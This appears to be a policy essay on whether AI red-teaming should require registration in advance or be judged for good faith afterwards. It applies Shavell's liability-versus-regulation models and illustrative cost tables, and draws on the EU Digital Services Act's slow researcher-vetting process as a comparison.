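Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two ways of making people careful. Regulation requires them to meet a safety standard before they act, while liability lets them choose their own precautions but makes them pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), he identified four considerations that determine which works better. Registration resembles regulation and good-faith conditions resemble liability, although a researcher who meets good-faith conditions may owe nothing even if her test causes damage.

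A red-teamer usually knows more about the risk of her test than a registrar does, because she knows which prompts she will send and what she will do with the answers, while the registrar sees only a form. For most tests, this favors judging her afterwards. Registration makes more sense when the developer or the government knows about a danger that she doesn't, such as which details of a laboratory method would most help someone make a weapon.

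The threat of a lawsuit gives testers too little reason to prevent harm they can't pay for. A student with $5,000 in savings can lose no more than that, whether her test does $50,000 of damage or $5 million. This favors registration for tests that could do great harm, but this limit hardly matters when the worst likely result is that a model produces an offensive joke.

Judging good faith afterwards depends on being able to find the tester. A tester who uses her own paid account leaves a name and a log of her prompts, but someone who runs a downloaded model and posts the results anonymously may never be found. In theory, that risk favors requiring registration before testing. But a person nobody can find can also ignore the register, so registration solves the problem only where somebody controls access to the model.

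Liability requires lawyers, courts and the parties' time, as Shavell notes elsewhere, but mostly when something has gone wrong. A registrar has to process every project. Administrative cost therefore favors judging good faith afterwards, unless disputes are common or very expensive.

Together, the four considerations favor judging ordinary chatbot testing afterwards and requiring registration for a small number of dangerous tests. Shavell similarly concluded that, in the law generally, societies sensibly leave typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

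### Why using both can cost less

A legislature can require registration before testing and also judge good faith afterwards. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows mathematically when regulation beforehand and liability afterwards work better together than either does alone.

In the model, a person who spends *x* on precautions has a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. The best spending for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. But the person minimizes their own expected costs, which are *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)* if victims sue with probability *q* and the person has assets *y*. Here *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The person will usually spend too little unless victims always sue and the person can always pay.

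A regulator doesn't know how much harm each person could do, so it has to set one standard based on the average. That standard is too strict for safe projects and too lax for dangerous ones.

An invented example shows how the two can correct each other. Suppose nine tests in ten could do $4,000 of harm and the tenth could do $100,000. If a tester spends *x* dollars on precautions, the chance that a test causes its harm is *p(x) = 10/(100 + x)*, which is 10% with no spending, 5% at $100, 2% at $400 and 1% at $900. Victims sue one time in four, and testers can always pay.

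| Rule | Spending on an ordinary test | Spending on a dangerous test | Average cost per test, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0 | $400 | $600 |
| One standard for everyone | $269 | $269 | $638 |
| Both | $100 | $400 | $510 |
| Ideal | $100 | $900 | $460 |

Under liability alone, the ordinary tester spends nothing, because $100 of precautions would save her only $50 in expected damages. A standard requiring $100 of precautions corrects that. It can be much lower than the $269 that would be best without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the dangerous tester spend $400.

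Shavell proves that this holds generally if liability is strong enough to make some people do more than the standard alone would require. If liability is too weak for that, adding it to regulation achieves nothing. If victims always sue and injurers can always pay, liability alone is ideal.

For AI red-teaming, the result suggests a short list of precautions for everybody, with stricter judgment afterwards if something goes wrong. But it depends on assumptions that don't all fit: that everybody obeys the standard, that the regulator knows how risks vary across the group, and that everyone has the same assets and the same chance of being sued. The model also leaves out administrative costs. In the example, combining required precautions with liability saves $90 per test compared with liability alone, so a register that cost more than $90 per test would cancel the saving.

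The model also assumes that the activity goes ahead whichever rule applies. A factory owner who gives up a dangerous process loses the profit. A researcher who gives up a test may lose very little, but the public loses the warning she would have given. Both designs can therefore deter more testing than is good for the public, and Shavell's calculation doesn't count that loss.

Another difference is that people in Shavell's model pay for harm even if they were careful. Good-faith conditions are closer to negligence, under which a careful person owes nothing. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that negligence alone is inefficient where there is uncertainty, and that a safety standard set in advance can correct this. A researcher who can't predict whether a court will consider her methods proportionate faces this kind of uncertainty.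 The safety standard should be lower than if it were used alone, as in Shavell's model. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's paper, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

Combining safety regulation with liability can also help when money can't fully compensate the victim, such as after a death or serious injury, according to *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019). Few chatbot tests risk such harm, but one that produced usable instructions for a biological weapon might.

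### When registration pays for itself

Simple arithmetic is enough to compare the administrative costs of the two approaches. The figures below are illustrative because nobody appears to have published the cost of registering an AI test or resolving a dispute over one.

Suppose registering a project costs $200 and a dispute costs $20,000. Registering 1,000 projects costs $200,000, the same as ten disputes. If registration prevented every dispute, it would save money only when more than 1% of projects would otherwise lead to a dispute.

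Registration is unlikely to prevent every dispute, because people can still argue about whether a test followed its plan. If it prevented half of them, the break-even rate would double to 2%. The rate would double again, to 4%, if each researcher also spent $200 worth of her own time on the registration form.

The gap widens when the comparison includes research that registration delays or prevents. Suppose five in 1,000 projects would end in dispute, and registration would prevent all five disputes. Suppose also that waiting for approval costs the average project $300, perhaps because the developer changes the model and the researcher has to repeat early tests, and that registration deters 50 more projects than good-faith conditions would, each worth $5,000 to the public.

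| Cost for 1,000 registered projects | Register everyone | Judge only disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | $200,000 | – |
| Disputes | – | $100,000 |
| Delay | $300,000 | – |
| Extra research deterred | $250,000 | – |
| Total before any harm | $750,000 | $100,000 |

Registration costs $650,000 more, or $650 per project, so it has to prevent at least that much more harm to be worthwhile. If one project in 10,000 would cause a serious accident that registration would prevent, the accident would have to cost at least $6.5 million. A leak of billing records might cost less than that. If the accident were a $100 million shutdown of a hospital network, registration would prevent an average of $10,000 of harm per project, far more than the extra $650 it costs.

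Irreversible harm strengthens the case further. A legislature might reasonably spend more than the expected loss to prevent such harm, especially when it can't estimate well how likely the harm is.

These larger harms justify registration only if it can prevent them. If it prevents only half of them, because the registrar misses dangerous plans or researchers ignore the plans they had approved, an accident must be twice as large to justify registration. Registration also does harm when the registrar wrongly rejects researchers, and when criminals keep exploiting a flaw while a researcher waits for permission.

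The cost of delay, which depends on how long approval takes, is probably the most uncertain figure in the table. A new European system for researchers gives some idea of how slow approval can be.

### A working comparison in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines. Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data, such as the results of a platform's internal experiments. Other researchers can collect public data without a regulator's approval if they meet certain conditions. Article 40 doesn't give researchers immunity from liability for testing an AI system, so it is mainly useful here as evidence of how the two procedures work.

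The vetted route opened in October 2025 and works much like project registration, because each application must specify the research it relates to. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, there are seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, have adequate data security and publish their results free of charge. Their request must be necessary and proportionate, and their study must concern systemic risks in the EU. The regulator makes the final decision for most of the largest platforms because they are based in Ireland.

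Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained data this way, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarizes a conference talk reporting that there were still no approvals in mid-September, almost eleven months after the route opened.

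Tech Policy Press calculated that the rules allow up to 175 working days, or nearly nine months, for the whole process, with a response to the application within about four months. The regulators also question applicants over several rounds before considering approval, which presumably explains some of the additional time.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first rejections. Their team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content on TikTok. They were refused on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days, having failed five of the seven conditions. Although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, they couldn't prove they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts.

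Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulators, and say that they applied before much of the guidance existed and that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. But their advice to future applicants shows that much of the cost falls outside the regulator's budget. They recommend involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer, information security staff and data managers from the start, which is help a freelancer wouldn't have. If two universities take part, they may also need a contract on who is liable for a data leak.

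Some applicants didn't need vetting. Germany's regulator reported nine applications by January 2026. Researchers had withdrawn six of them because the simpler public route was enough (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). By June it had forwarded three applications to Ireland, where one had failed and two were still open, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). An AI register could waste effort in the same way if its rules didn't make clear which tests were exempt.

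Staffing is another constraint. In January 2026, with the first decisions only weeks away, the Irish regulator was still advertising for an assistant director for vetted researchers (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). PhysioNet, an established system that gives approved researchers access to medical data, warned of significant delays after staffing changes in the group that runs it (PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*, 2026).

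An AI register could need a large staff even if each decision were quick. If 10,000 people filed testing plans each year and each plan took four hours to check, the work would occupy about 25 full-time employees. A register that accepted complete forms automatically would need far fewer employees, but it would catch fewer dangerous plans.

An established system of advance review can handle a steady volume of requests. A French committee that controls access to confidential government data considers nearly 750 a year, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. The committee is now studying broader permits combined with continuous checks on how researchers use the data. This would move some of the checking from before the research to during it.

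### Public data without formal vetting

The route for public data avoids the regulators' queue, but it has produced many disputes. To get the data in bulk from a platform, researchers must apply to that platform, which decides whether they meet the conditions. X accepted only 4.7% of these requests, according to European Commission findings reported in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). TikTok approved about three-quarters of its applications, according to Bruns, so a researcher's chances depend heavily on which company decides.

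In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X challenged the decision in court in February 2026. That month, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data for research before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. German courts usually expect people who want urgent orders to act within one or two months, so a researcher who spends longer than that negotiating with a platform can lose the right to a quick ruling.

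Researchers can also scrape public data themselves, copying it automatically from web pages. This is the closest parallel to good-faith conditions, because researchers who meet the legal conditions don't need approval first. According to *Digital Services Act*, a 2026 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the Commission believes that platforms can't impose a general ban on such scraping in their terms, and that a delay of more than two months in handling a data request is too long.

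In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's promises to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data, to make decisions faster, and to provide free access to its data service. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, warns that researchers will have to apply to find out whether X keeps these promises. The Commission accepted the remedies more than two years after its first formal steps against X, even though it could impose large fines.

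The comparison with AI testing is imperfect because access to platform data can be more or less risky than testing a model. Non-public data can reveal millions of people's private behavior, so access to it deserves a stricter check than most chatbot tests. Public posts are already visible to everyone, whereas a jailbreak can create something harmful that did not exist before.

AI researchers may soon use the vetted route. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web, and the additional duties apply from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Applications for ChatGPT's internal data will go to the same Irish regulator. An approved researcher could study, for example, how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical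 advice in real conversations. If she then tried to provoke that advice from her own account, OpenAI could still suspend the account.
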